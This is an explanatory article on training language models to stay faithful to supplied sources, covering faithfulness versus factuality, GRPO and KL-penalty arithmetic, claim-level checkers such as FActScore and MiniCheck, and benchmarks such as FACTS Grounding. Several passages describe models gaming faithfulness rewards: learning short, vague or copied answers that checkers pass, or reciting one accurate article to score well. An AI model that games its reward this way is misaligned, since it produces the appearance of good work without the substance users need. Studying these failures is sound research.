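# Training language models to stay faithful to external sources

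## What it means for an answer to agree with its sources

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities it learned from an enormous body of text. It can produce fluent sentences about almost anything this way, including false ones. One remedy is to train the model to make statements supported by an outside document, called a source, such as a web page found by a search, a report the user pasted into the conversation, or a legal or medical reference collection. The training uses fairly standard methods, mostly preference pairs and reinforcement learning, but the target is less standard because "agrees with the source" can mean several things, and the model will learn whichever of them the training rewards.

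Researchers call the model being trained the policy model. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each situation to probabilities over the possible actions. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is a complete answer. Asked when a certain museum opened, a policy model might answer "1934" seven times in ten and "1931" the other three, and training changes those probabilities.

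A model's memory is what it learned in earlier training and can state without a document in the prompt. Papers call this "parametric knowledge" because it is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Memory is thin on obscure and local facts and contains nothing about events after the training text ends. To fill these gaps, a search step retrieves documents relevant to the question, and software places them in the prompt before the model answers. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model can then take a fact from its memory or from the documents, and the two can conflict.

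### Faithful and true

For example, a visitor might ask a model when a museum opened. The prompt contains the museum's leaflet, which gives the year as 1931, but the model learned 1934 in training.

Faithfulness is whether the source supports what the answer states. Factuality is whether what the answer states is true of the world. To judge the first, a reader needs only the leaflet. To judge the second, the reader has to know when the museum really opened, and either year could be right:

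| Answer | Faithful to the leaflet? | True if the museum opened in 1931? | True if it opened in 1934? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1931." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "It opened in 1934." | No | No | Yes |

An answer can be faithful or unfaithful to its source, and true or false, in any combination. If the leaflet has a misprint, an answer that repeats it is faithful but false, while one that corrects it is unfaithful but true. What a model should do about a misprint is a separate problem. People can check whether an answer is faithful using only the leaflet, which is a large part of why they build training rewards on faithfulness.

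The distinction between faithfulness and factual accuracy predates chatbots. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew it in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, which studied programs that summarize a BBC article in one sentence. They counted a summary as containing a hallucination if the article didn't support every part of it. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the article, while an extrinsic one adds material from elsewhere. Extrinsic material can still be true. One article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London didn't mention the year of the election, but a model's summary correctly gave it as 2016. The BBC journalist's own summary also included the year, so it too contains a hallucination under this definition.

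Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus among researchers on whether a summariser should get credit for adding true information that isn't in the source. They favoured tolerating such additions when they improve the summary. But when trained annotators read summaries of 500 articles for their study, they found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. At least for the systems of the time, a rule that allowed outside information would have let in about ten errors for each true addition.

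Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that many such disputes come from leaving the standard of truth unstated. In their example, a prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. A model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation would mark this wrong because it contradicts the text, while someone who works on general question answering would mark it right. On their account, one has to specify both the reference that claims are judged against, such as the supplied document or the real world, and a rule for which information takes priority when two pieces conflict. If the leaflet is the reference and nothing outside it may override it, "1934" is an error even if the museum did open in 1934.

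Definitions of faithfulness disagree about claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Suppose the model writes that the museum opened in 1931 and has a café, and the leaflet mentions no café. Maynez and colleagues would count the café as a hallucination. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same strict test, under which a faithful text contains nothing that contradicts the given knowledge and nothing that a reader cannot verify from it. The formal definition in Liu and colleagues rules out only claims that are false, so it allows claims whose status is unknown. Training rewards differ in the same way. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give an answer full marks whenever their checker, a model that compares the answer with documents, finds no contradiction, so mentioning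 the café is not penalized. Under a reward for support, mentioning it lowers the model's reward even if the café exists.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested how often a model's memory overrides the source, using a setup similar to the museum case. They took local Czech and Slovak facts, made false versions by swapping in other names, places and dates of the same kind, and had nine open-weight models (which anyone can download) turn each small set of facts into sentences. When a false input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year, despite an instruction to use only the input and preserve every value.

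Such slips were uncommon. On a scale from 1 to 5, false inputs lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.049 compared with true ones, and the largest models scored 4.92 on false inputs against 4.94 on true ones. The overall gap was 0.177 when the same texts were scored by a different checker, whose scores agreed less well with those of human annotators, so models may resist false inputs less than they appear to. Restating a short list of facts is also easier than answering a visitor's question because it gives a model less opportunity to rely on memory, so the small gap might not carry over.

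### Attribution to identified sources

Much of this field judges individual sentences by a standard called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), which Hannah Rashkin and colleagues set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A sentence meets the standard if an ordinary reader who has the source at hand would agree with it once "According to this source" is put in front. For example, if a leaflet gives 1931 as the year a museum opened, the sentence "The museum opened in 1934" fails when checked against the leaflet, even if historians agree that 1934 is correct.

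To pass the test, the system has to identify the relevant part of a specific source; it isn't enough that some page somewhere would support the sentence. The sentence also has to make sense to the reader in the context of the conversation, because nobody can check "it opened then" without knowing what "it" and "then" refer to. Whether a sentence passes can also depend on when it is written, since "The museum opened 95 years ago" follows from the leaflet only in 2026. Finally, the source has to support the whole sentence. "The museum, which opened in 1931, is the oldest in the county" fails if the leaflet has nothing about other museums, even though it supports the opening date the visitor asked about. This is why many later methods split answers into claims, single statements that a checker can assess one at a time, and score the share that passes.

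AIS measures whether an answer is faithful to its source, not whether it is true. A model can achieve both by putting the attribution in the answer. "The leaflet gives 1931" is faithful, and it is true whichever year the museum opened, though it may not satisfy a visitor who wants to know the actual year.

"Faithfulness" can also mean that the reasoning a model writes out reflects the process that produced its answer. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), many researchers confuse this with faithfulness to the input. *The Knowledge Alignment Problem* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses "knowledge alignment" to mean matching the terms of a user's question to the entries in a stored database. Its system, MixAlign, tackles this by asking the user clarifying questions, without any training.

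### Who sees the documents during training

A developer who wants to train for agreement with the leaflet has to decide whether the model gets to read it.

In open-book training, the prompt includes the document. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup and defines the policy as the probability of an answer given both the question and the retrieved documents. The model has to learn to find the relevant passage among the irrelevant ones and base its answer on it, even when it remembers something different. If training works, the model becomes more likely to answer "1931" whenever the prompt includes a leaflet that contains 1931, and its answer changes when it is given a different leaflet.

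In closed-book training, the model gets only the question and answers from memory, so the policy is the probability of an answer given the question alone. Only the checker has the documents. In Chen and colleagues' version, the model writes an answer, a retriever pulls passages from web pages saved in advance, and a second model looks for conflicts between the answer and the passages. If the model answers "1934" and the checker's leaflet gives 1931, the answer gets no reward. Training can then lead the model to prefer 1931 for this museum, to leave out years when its memory is unreliable, or to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it doesn't know.

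Open-book training is meant to make the model follow the source it is given. In closed-book training, the user never sees the checker's documents, and agreement with them matters only because they are probably true. Chen and colleagues describe their reward as a proxy for factual correctness. If the leaflet has a misprint, closed-book training makes the model less likely to give a correct answer from memory. An open-book model learns nothing wrong about reading from the same misprint, but it gives the visitor a false year, the kind of answer that Tan and colleagues call "faithfully wrong". They add a separate reward for correct answers to counter this.

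### How training moves the probabilities

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. In the museum case, an example might be "1931, according to the leaflet". SFT doesn't score the model's own answers, so it doesn't directly penalize the model's tendency to answer "1934".

In preference training, people, or models standing in for them, choose the answer they prefer from two responses to the same prompt. In the classic version, a reward model learns to predict these choices and then scores new answers, and the policy model trains to score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the chosen and rejected answers. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify. Nothing in it requires the person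 comparing two answers to check either one against the source, so a warm, detailed answer can be chosen even if it gets a year wrong.

A reward is just a number attached to an answer, with higher meaning better. It can come from a reward model that has learned people's tastes, or from a checker that compares the answer with a source, and the machinery that turns the number into a changed model is the same in both cases. Much of the work on faithfulness uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. For each question the current model writes a group of answers and each answer gets its reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer, which measures how it did compared with the rest of its group:

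advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the leaflet also mentions that the museum occupies a former customs house, and the visitor asks about the year and the building. The model writes four answers. Each answer makes two claims, and its reward is the share of them that the leaflet supports.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
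|---|---|---|---|
| 1931, former customs house | 1 | +0.5 | about +1.4 |
| 1934, former customs house | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1931, former mill | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1934, former mill | 0 | −0.5 | about −1.4 |

The mean is 0.5. The squared differences from the mean are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.125, or about 0.35. Dividing 0.5 by 0.35 gives about 1.4. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Here, dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four, as some software does, gives advantages of about ±1.2.

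Training now makes the first answer more probable and the last one less probable. It neither raises nor lowers the probability of the middle two directly, though each contains an error. GRPO in its basic form also gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so it cannot reward "customs house" and penalize "1934" within the second answer. If all four answers had earned the same reward, good or bad, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

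Because the advantage is relative, it also doesn't show how good the answers are in absolute terms. Rewards of 0.9, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.8 give exactly the same advantages as the museum group, although the best and worst answers now barely differ. If longer answers get rewards of 0.25, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of about +1.7, even though three quarters of its claims lack support. That is larger than the advantage of the flawless answer in the table. Lambert traces this kind of effect to the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the answers score alike. One variant drops the division, and the museum advantages become +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. However, Lambert notes that a single success on a very hard question then counts for less, though it may be the most useful answer in the batch.

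The last piece is the KL penalty. KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. One takes the logarithm of each answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model, and averages this over the trained model's answers. Training then aims for the highest value of

average reward − β × KL divergence

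where β sets the price of moving. Lambert derives the policy that strikes the best balance: multiply each answer's starting probability by e raised to the power (reward ÷ β), then rescale so that everything adds up to one. Go back to the model that says "1931" three times in ten, and give "1931" a reward of 1 and "1934" a reward of 0. With β at 1 the ideal policy says "1931" only 54% of the time. With β at 0.1 the figure is above 99.9%. A heavy penalty holds the model close to its old habits, including the habit of trusting a wrong memory over a leaflet.

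A light penalty for departing from the starting model can make answers worse, because a reward for faithfulness covers only part of what makes an answer good, and the starting model's habits protect the rest. With β at 0.001, Chen and colleagues' model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contradict anything, and its ratings on a general test of answer quality fell. Tripling β to 0.003 kept the answers informative. Many training recipes omit the penalty; *AgentMath* (2025) does so to let the model explore more freely. That is probably safer in mathematics, where a short wrong answer is still wrong. When the reward is for faithfulness, a vague answer such as "The museum opened in the twentieth century" will pass any checker, because it is faithful to the leaflet and true in either case.

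## How a checker decides whether a source supports a claim

In the GRPO example, each answer's reward was the share of its claims that the leaflet supports, as if a person had looked up each one. During training, a checker has to do this for many thousands of answers without human review. It usually splits each answer into claims or sentences, finds the passages relevant to each one, judges whether those passages support it, and averages the verdicts.

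Suppose the leaflet states that the museum opened in 1931, occupies a former customs house, closes on Mondays and admits children free. A visitor asks for an overview, and the model writes: "The museum opened in 1934 in a former customs house. It closes on Mondays, admits children free and has a café."

| Claim | What the leaflet has | Supported? | Contradicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1934 | 1931 | No | Yes |
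| It occupies a former customs house | The same | Yes | No |
| It closes on Mondays | The same | Yes | No |
| It admits children free | The same | Yes | No |
| It has a café | Nothing | No | No |

The leaflet supports three claims out of five, so the answer scores 0.6.

### Scoring claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made this share a standard measure. They asked models for short biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. For an answer y with a list of claims A and a source C, the score is

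f(y) = (1 ÷ |A|) × Σ 1[C supports a]

Here |A| is the number of claims, the sum runs over every claim a in the list, and 1[…] is 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of f over the questions it doesn't refuse to answer. Every claim has the same weight, so a wrong opening year lowers the score as much as an invented café. The formula also assumes that support is yes-or-no and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Wikipedia biographies mostly fit those assumptions, but search results on a disputed event would not.

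Scoring by sentence gives a different number. Both sentences in the museum answer contain one bad claim, so if the leaflet has to support a whole sentence, the answer scores 0 out of 2. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, which is why they preferred smaller units. Sentences are cheaper to check, though, and some training rewards use them. In Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, the reward for an answer with n sentences is

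R(y) = (1 ÷ n) × Σ 1[g(s, P) ≥ κ]

where g(s, P) is the checker's probability that the passages P support the sentence s, and κ is the threshold for a pass. (Such checkers are lenient towards sentences copied from the passages, which matters a lot once a model trains against them.)

Min and colleagues first paid people to check the facts in biographies written by language models. A biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the model that wrote it, and cost about $4 to check. They then built an automatic checker that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each fact is true. For each model that wrote biographies, the best variant of the checker came within 2 points of the human score.

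Closely matching the human score is a weaker result than it sounds, because a checker can do so while misjudging many individual facts. Human reviewers gave InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, a score of 42.5%. A checker that tossed a coin for every fact would give it 50%, only 7.5 points off, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel in an average. In the same experiments, ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller open model did, but its mistakes were mostly approvals of unsupported facts, so it often overestimated the overall score. The overall score is what matters for ranking models, but a training reward compares single answers with each other, so it needs the individual verdicts to be right.

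Biographies are also unusually easy to split. Longer answers to everyday questions contain advice, comparisons and opinions, and a splitter that turns everything into a claim sends these to the checker too. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of an answer that likens a plant pigment to a superhero cape. Its method extracts only verifiable claims about events or states, and uses the neighbouring sentences to replace words like "it" with names. An earlier method, SAFE, turned one statement about a museum on Napoleon into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". Such trivial claims nearly always pass, so they inflate the score. Annotators who compared the two methods' lists preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

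VeriScore then searches Google for each claim, collects up to ten results and has a language model judge the claim against them. With commercial models, this cost $1,038 for 400 answers, or about $2.60 each. Song and colleagues also trained smaller open models that avoid the commercial models' fees, but checking was still slow. The original program takes about two minutes per answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, which made it fast enough to use in reinforcement learning.

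Some claims can't be checked by splitting them into smaller ones. One answer stated that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without establishing that one solidified the other. Checkers tend to label claims like this unsupported, whether or not the connection is true, because no search result makes it.

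### Two choices that change the score

The museum answer scores 0.6 if the checker counts only claims that the leaflet supports. If it counts every claim that the leaflet doesn't contradict, the claim about the café also passes and the score is 0.8.

The gap in scores can be far wider with real search results. Annotators in Song and colleagues' study compared 320 claims with search results and marked 55% as supported and only 2.8% as contradicted. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the results had nothing on some part of the claim. Song and colleagues count both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, which would give a score of 55%. The same claims would score about 97% under Chen and colleagues' rule, which penalizes only contradictions.

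If the retriever misses the page that would settle a claim, a rule that requires support penalizes the claim even if it is true, while a rule that looks for contradictions accepts it even if it is false. This happens all the time in closed-book training, and neither mistake is obviously worse. In open-book training the model already has the document, so an omission from the document is evidence about where a claim came from. If the leaflet doesn't mention a café, the model got the café from somewhere else, and there is good reason for a faithfulness reward to withhold credit.

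The other choice is whether to measure only precision, the share of an answer's claims that pass. The one-line answer "It closes on Mondays" has a precision of 100% if that claim passes, however much the answer leaves out. Min and colleagues acknowledged this problem and gave the example of a biography of Mary I of England that was accurate throughout but never explained how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

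VeriScore adds recall, which measures whether the answer contains enough supported facts. Let S be the number of supported claims, |A| the number of all claims and K the number that counts as enough:

precision P = S ÷ |A|

recall R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

With K at 5, the museum answer has a precision and a recall of 0.6, so its F1@K is also 0.6. The one-line answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and its F1@K drops to 0.33. (Citation precision and recall are separate measures, which concern the references attached to an answer.)

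Nobody knows how many facts a good answer should contain, so K is a convention. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims across all the models they compare, which was 32 for a set of prompts asking for detailed explanations and 11 for a set of ordinary chatbot conversations. This choice favours long answers. Two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 56.0 and 43.5 on average, a difference Song and colleagues attribute to length, since the first wrote about 16 sentences per answer and the second about 9. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, sets K to the median number of supported claims instead. This gives a lower K, so its scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

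This kind of recall also doesn't measure whether a response answers the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that a model could recite the same accurate Wikipedia article to every user and score very well on both precision and detail.

### Small trained checkers

The judging step takes the most compute, but it often doesn't need a large language model. The older approach is based on textual entailment, a task in which a classifier reads two texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. When the first text is a source and the second is a claim, "implies" means that the source supports the claim. AlignScore, a well-known checker of this type, has 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It was trained on 4.7 million examples from several related tasks.

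*MiniCheck* (2024) argues that such classifiers fail when one sentence contains several facts and when the evidence for a fact is spread over several sentences. Its example is an interview about airlines that describe the weather and labour problems as beyond their control. A model's summary included the words "but experts disagree". The expert had said "I understand" about the weather and objected only to the claim about labour. Three of the four facts in the summary sentence are correct, so a checker that looks only for a general match will pass it.

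The remedy was to generate training examples with these difficulties. GPT-4 takes a claim that has been split into facts and, for each fact, writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For "the museum opened in 1931", these might be "The museum opened in the same year as the railway station" and "The station dates from 1931". GPT-4 then writes one document containing all the sentences and another with one of them missing. The two documents are nearly alike, but only the first supports the claim. A second procedure starts with real documents, uses GPT-4 to summarize parts of them, and then deletes sentences from the documents.

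About 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment collection were enough to train a MiniCheck model with 770 million parameters. It scored 74.7 on the paper's benchmark, against 75.3 for GPT-4 and 70.4 for AlignScore. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 in computing time with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. MiniCheck is cheap enough to use in a reward that scores hundreds of thousands of sentences.

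MiniCheck gives a probability and no reason, so a person can't see which word in a claim is unsupported. It compares the claim with one document at a time and accepts it if any document supports it. It therefore rejects a claim that needs evidence from two documents, unless software joins them first. It also reads each sentence without the ones before it. Having GPT-4 rewrite sentences to stand alone did not improve accuracy on the benchmark, but *MiniCheck* still recommends the step when the checker has to search for evidence.

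### Reading the whole answer at once

A large language model can also check a complete answer against the source and give one verdict. Chen and colleagues use the open-weight model Qwen3-32B this way. Because it doesn't process the documents again for every claim, it checks two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time. But the verdict is less detailed. An answer with one wrong year fails just as one with thirty invented facts does, and the verdict doesn't show where the errors are.

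Claim-by-claim scoring is popular, but it is unclear whether splitting a text into claims makes the verdicts more accurate. *MiniCheck* tested splitting on single sentences, which usually contain two to four facts. GPT-4's score rose from 75.3 to 75.6 while its cost doubled, and the MiniCheck model's score fell slightly. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared claim-by-claim and whole-summary checking on four sets of summaries. GPT-4o averaged 73.0 claim by claim and 77.4 with its best prompt for whole summaries. The prompts differed, so the gain may not all come from reading the summary whole. Results for small checkers were mixed. With whole summaries, the 355-million-parameter MiniCheck dropped from 68.8 to 62.5, while a later version with 7 billion parameters rose from 71.2 to 73.5.

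Splitting a claim into parts seems worth the extra computation mainly on long texts. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a system, sold by their company, that asks up to three models about each part of a claim and combines their answers. On full-length CNN articles with summaries of several sentences, the system caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, reading each summary whole, caught 21. In about half of the cases that the system got right and the single model got wrong, the system succeeded by checking the summary one sentence at a time and finding a single wrong detail, such as a swapped pair of names or a wrong time. With only 57 unsupported summaries, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the explanation is plausible because one wrong detail is easy to miss in a summary that is otherwise correct.

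### How well checkers agree with people

*MiniCheck* introduced the benchmark that most of this work now uses, LLM-AggreFact. It pools existing collections in which people marked whether a document supports a claim, including news summaries, meeting summaries, search engines' answers and Wikipedia sentences. It began with ten collections and now has eleven, with 29,320 test claims. The score is balanced accuracy:

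balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims that the checker passes + share of unsupported claims that it flags)

Plain accuracy would be misleading because about nine in ten claims in some of the collections are supported, so a checker that approved every claim would be about 90% accurate on them. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

In November 2026, the best systems scored just under 80. Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 79.51, with a 95% interval of 78.47 to 80.53. The best single model on the public leaderboard, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.45, so small differences among the top scores mean little. A general model can come close without special training. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists Qwen3-32B, which Chen and colleagues use as their checker, at 77.6.

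Progress has been slow by the standards of the field. On the ten original collections, nimble-v4-max averages about 78, three points above GPT-4 in early 2024. The human labels may be part of the reason. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 scored 59.2 then and the leading systems score between 59 and 61 now, while the same systems reach about 90 on other parts of the benchmark. Because models have improved much more elsewhere, there is some reason to suspect a problem with the ExpertQA test itself. People also disagree about whether a source supports a claim. In Song and colleagues' study, three annotators agreed completely on 82% of the claims that all of them judged.

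Two checkers with similar scores can make quite different mistakes. On a sample of the benchmark, Hobbs and Hinson found that one of their component models, with a balanced accuracy of 78.7, passed 89.5% of the supported claims but flagged only 67.8% of the unsupported ones. Another, with a balanced accuracy of 79.6, classified about 80% of each correctly. Using the first as a training reward would reward almost a third of the unsupported claims, while using the second would leave about a fifth of the supported claims unrewarded.

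RAGTruth, the newest of the eleven collections, most closely resembles open-book training. It contains about 18,000 responses that models wrote from supplied material, including answers to questions, descriptions of businesses from structured data, and news summaries. Annotators marked the exact words that were wrong. According to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), they sorted the errors into conflicts with the source and information with no basis in it, and labeled each as evident or subtle. In question answering, the share of answers with at least one error ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model.

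The leading checkers do well on single claims, with balanced accuracies of 87% to 90.5%, but finding bad answers is harder. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on several collections of naturally occurring errors, including RAGTruth. None scored above about 0.7 on F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of bad answers found. On one collection, scores fell by a further 0.09 to 0.23 when the source was longer than 5,000 characters. Detectors with specialised training can do better. One in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), trained on RAGTruth's training answers, found 78.5% of the bad answers in the test set, and 80.8% of its flags were right.

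The hardest material comes from FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten summaries each, chosen because existing checkers disagreed about them. The best general model in Tamber and colleagues' comparison, o3-mini, scored 68.8 on this set. Their own method, FaithJudge, shows the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. With FaithJudge, o3-mini scored 84.0 on FaithBench and about 85 on the three parts of RAGTruth. The 84.0 excludes ambiguous cases. When Tamber and colleagues counted those as errors too, another run of the same judge scored 77.6. Many of the ambiguous cases are summaries with true information that isn't in the article, and in the first experiment FaithJudge passed 50 of 84 such summaries.

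FaithJudge needs several human-annotated answers for each source, so it suits a fixed benchmark but can't be used on sources without them. The FACTS Grounding benchmark instead uses a panel of three models as judges, though in Tamber and colleagues' tests a panel did not always beat the best single judge. The most accurate judge may also be too expensive. Kochelka and colleagues found that, of the current models they compared, Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with their own annotations, but they ran their study with the cheaper Kimi K3.

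### What checker errors do to the score

In *Averaging Bias* (2026), Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of the sentences in news and other summaries, depending on the benchmark. It is therefore fair to assume that a good checker is right about nine times in ten. Because most claims in a modern model's answers are supported, many of its flags can be false alarms.

Take 1,000 claims, of which 5% are unsupported, and a checker that is right 90% of the time on each kind:

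| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Supported claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The checker flags 14% of the claims as unsupported, nearly three times the true rate. Only 45 of its 140 flags are correct, or about a third. Its passes are much more reliable, since 855 of the 860 claims it passes are supported.

Real figures are similar. In the RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact, 1,269 of 16,371 claims are unsupported, or 7.8%. Hobbs and Hinson's system flags 90.8% of those and wrongly flags 15.1% of the rest. That gives about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 false ones, so again only a third are right. One of its component models had a lower balanced accuracy on the same claims, 85.8 compared with 87.8, but nearly half of its flags were right because it flagged fewer supported claims. The detector trained on RAGTruth did much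 better, with four in five flags correct, largely because it judged whole answers, about 35% of which contained an error.

Someone who knows a checker's error rates can correct for them when estimating the average share of unsupported claims. With the rates above, the true share is (flagged share − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, so a flagged share of 0.14 gives (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.05, which matches the 5%. But the error rates change with the material. Hobbs and Hinson's system passed 96% of the supported claims in one collection and 60.5% in another, so a correction based on news summaries could be badly wrong for medical questions.

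A correction also doesn't help with single answers, which is where training needs it. Suppose the model writes two answers of 20 claims each, and the source supports every claim in the first and all but one in the second. With the same checker and independent errors, the first answer scores 0.90 on average and the second 0.86. Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the answer with the unsupported claim gets the higher reward about 24% of the time. GRPO then raises the probability of the worse answer relative to the better one. Over many questions, these random errors largely average out, though they slow learning. If the checker's errors always favour the same kind of sentence, they don't average out, and the model can learn to write that kind of sentence.

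## How faithful current systems are to their sources

A system that searches the web may give a museum visitor the wrong year because the search returned a page about another museum, or because the model misstated the year given in the right source. Training for faithfulness addresses the second kind of error. The measurements that best isolate this error put the document in the prompt, so retrieval cannot affect the result.

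### With the document in the prompt

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark of 1,719 prompts, 859 of which stay private so that developers can't tune their models to them. Each prompt combines a document from the web, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000, and cover medicine, law, technology, finance and retail. The prompt writers avoided tasks that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so most failures are errors in reading the document or reporting what it says.

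Several judge models then assess each answer twice. They first decide whether it meets the request at all, and an answer that fails counts as wrong, however well grounded it is. This step is necessary because a nearly empty answer can be perfectly faithful. For example, when asked for the main reasons that a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model might reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."

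In the original version, an answer failed this step only if all three judges rejected it. The step lowered scores by 1 to 5 points, enough to move Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. Ordinary models don't often write such empty answers.

The second judgement is about grounding, and a judge passes an answer only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. Each judge's score is the share of answers it passes, and the final score is the average of the judges' scores. Jacovi and colleagues used judges from three companies because models rated their own answers about 3% higher than other models' answers.

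Scoring whole answers gives lower numbers than scoring individual claims. If each answer contains 20 claims and each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported by the document, only about 67% of answers will be free of errors. A model can therefore score 67 even if it rarely strays from the document.

### Why a score of 88 became 74

LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, which lists scores from version 1 of the benchmark, gives a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro 87.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 85.3. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025), which uses version 2, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.9. The scores fell because the judging changed, not because the models became less faithful. Version 2 keeps the same prompts but replaces the three older judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changes the judges' instructions.

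Cheng and colleagues tested old and new judges on the same 320 answers, which people had already marked as grounded or not. The precision and recall they report are enough to work out how many answers of each kind a judge passed:

| Judge | Grounded answers passed | Ungrounded answers passed | All answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 99% | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 88% | 71% | 85% |
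| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 79% | 72% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 83% | 51% | 77% |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 73% | 32% | 64% |

The old judges would have given this set of answers an average score of 86, and the new ones 70. This 16-point drop is close to the drops of about 14 and 15 points for the two Gemini models. A model could easily score 88 on version 1 and 74 on version 2 without any change in its behaviour.

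Human graders passed 79% of the 320 answers, so the old judges were too generous and the new ones are, on balance, too strict. This is mainly because GPT-5, one of the new judges, rejects more than a quarter of the answers that people accept. The new judges are better at telling good answers from bad, which matters for ranking models, but a score of 69 is weak evidence that 31% of a model's answers are unfaithful.

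### The FACTS suite

Version 2 of Grounding is one of four benchmarks in the FACTS suite. Parametric contains 2,104 short questions that the model must answer from memory. All of them have answers in Wikipedia, and none of five strong open-weight models could answer them. Search contains 1,884 questions that usually take several steps, and every model uses the same search engine. Multimodal contains about 1,500 questions on images. The overall score is the plain average of the four.

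| Model | Overall | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 62.4 | 41.8 |

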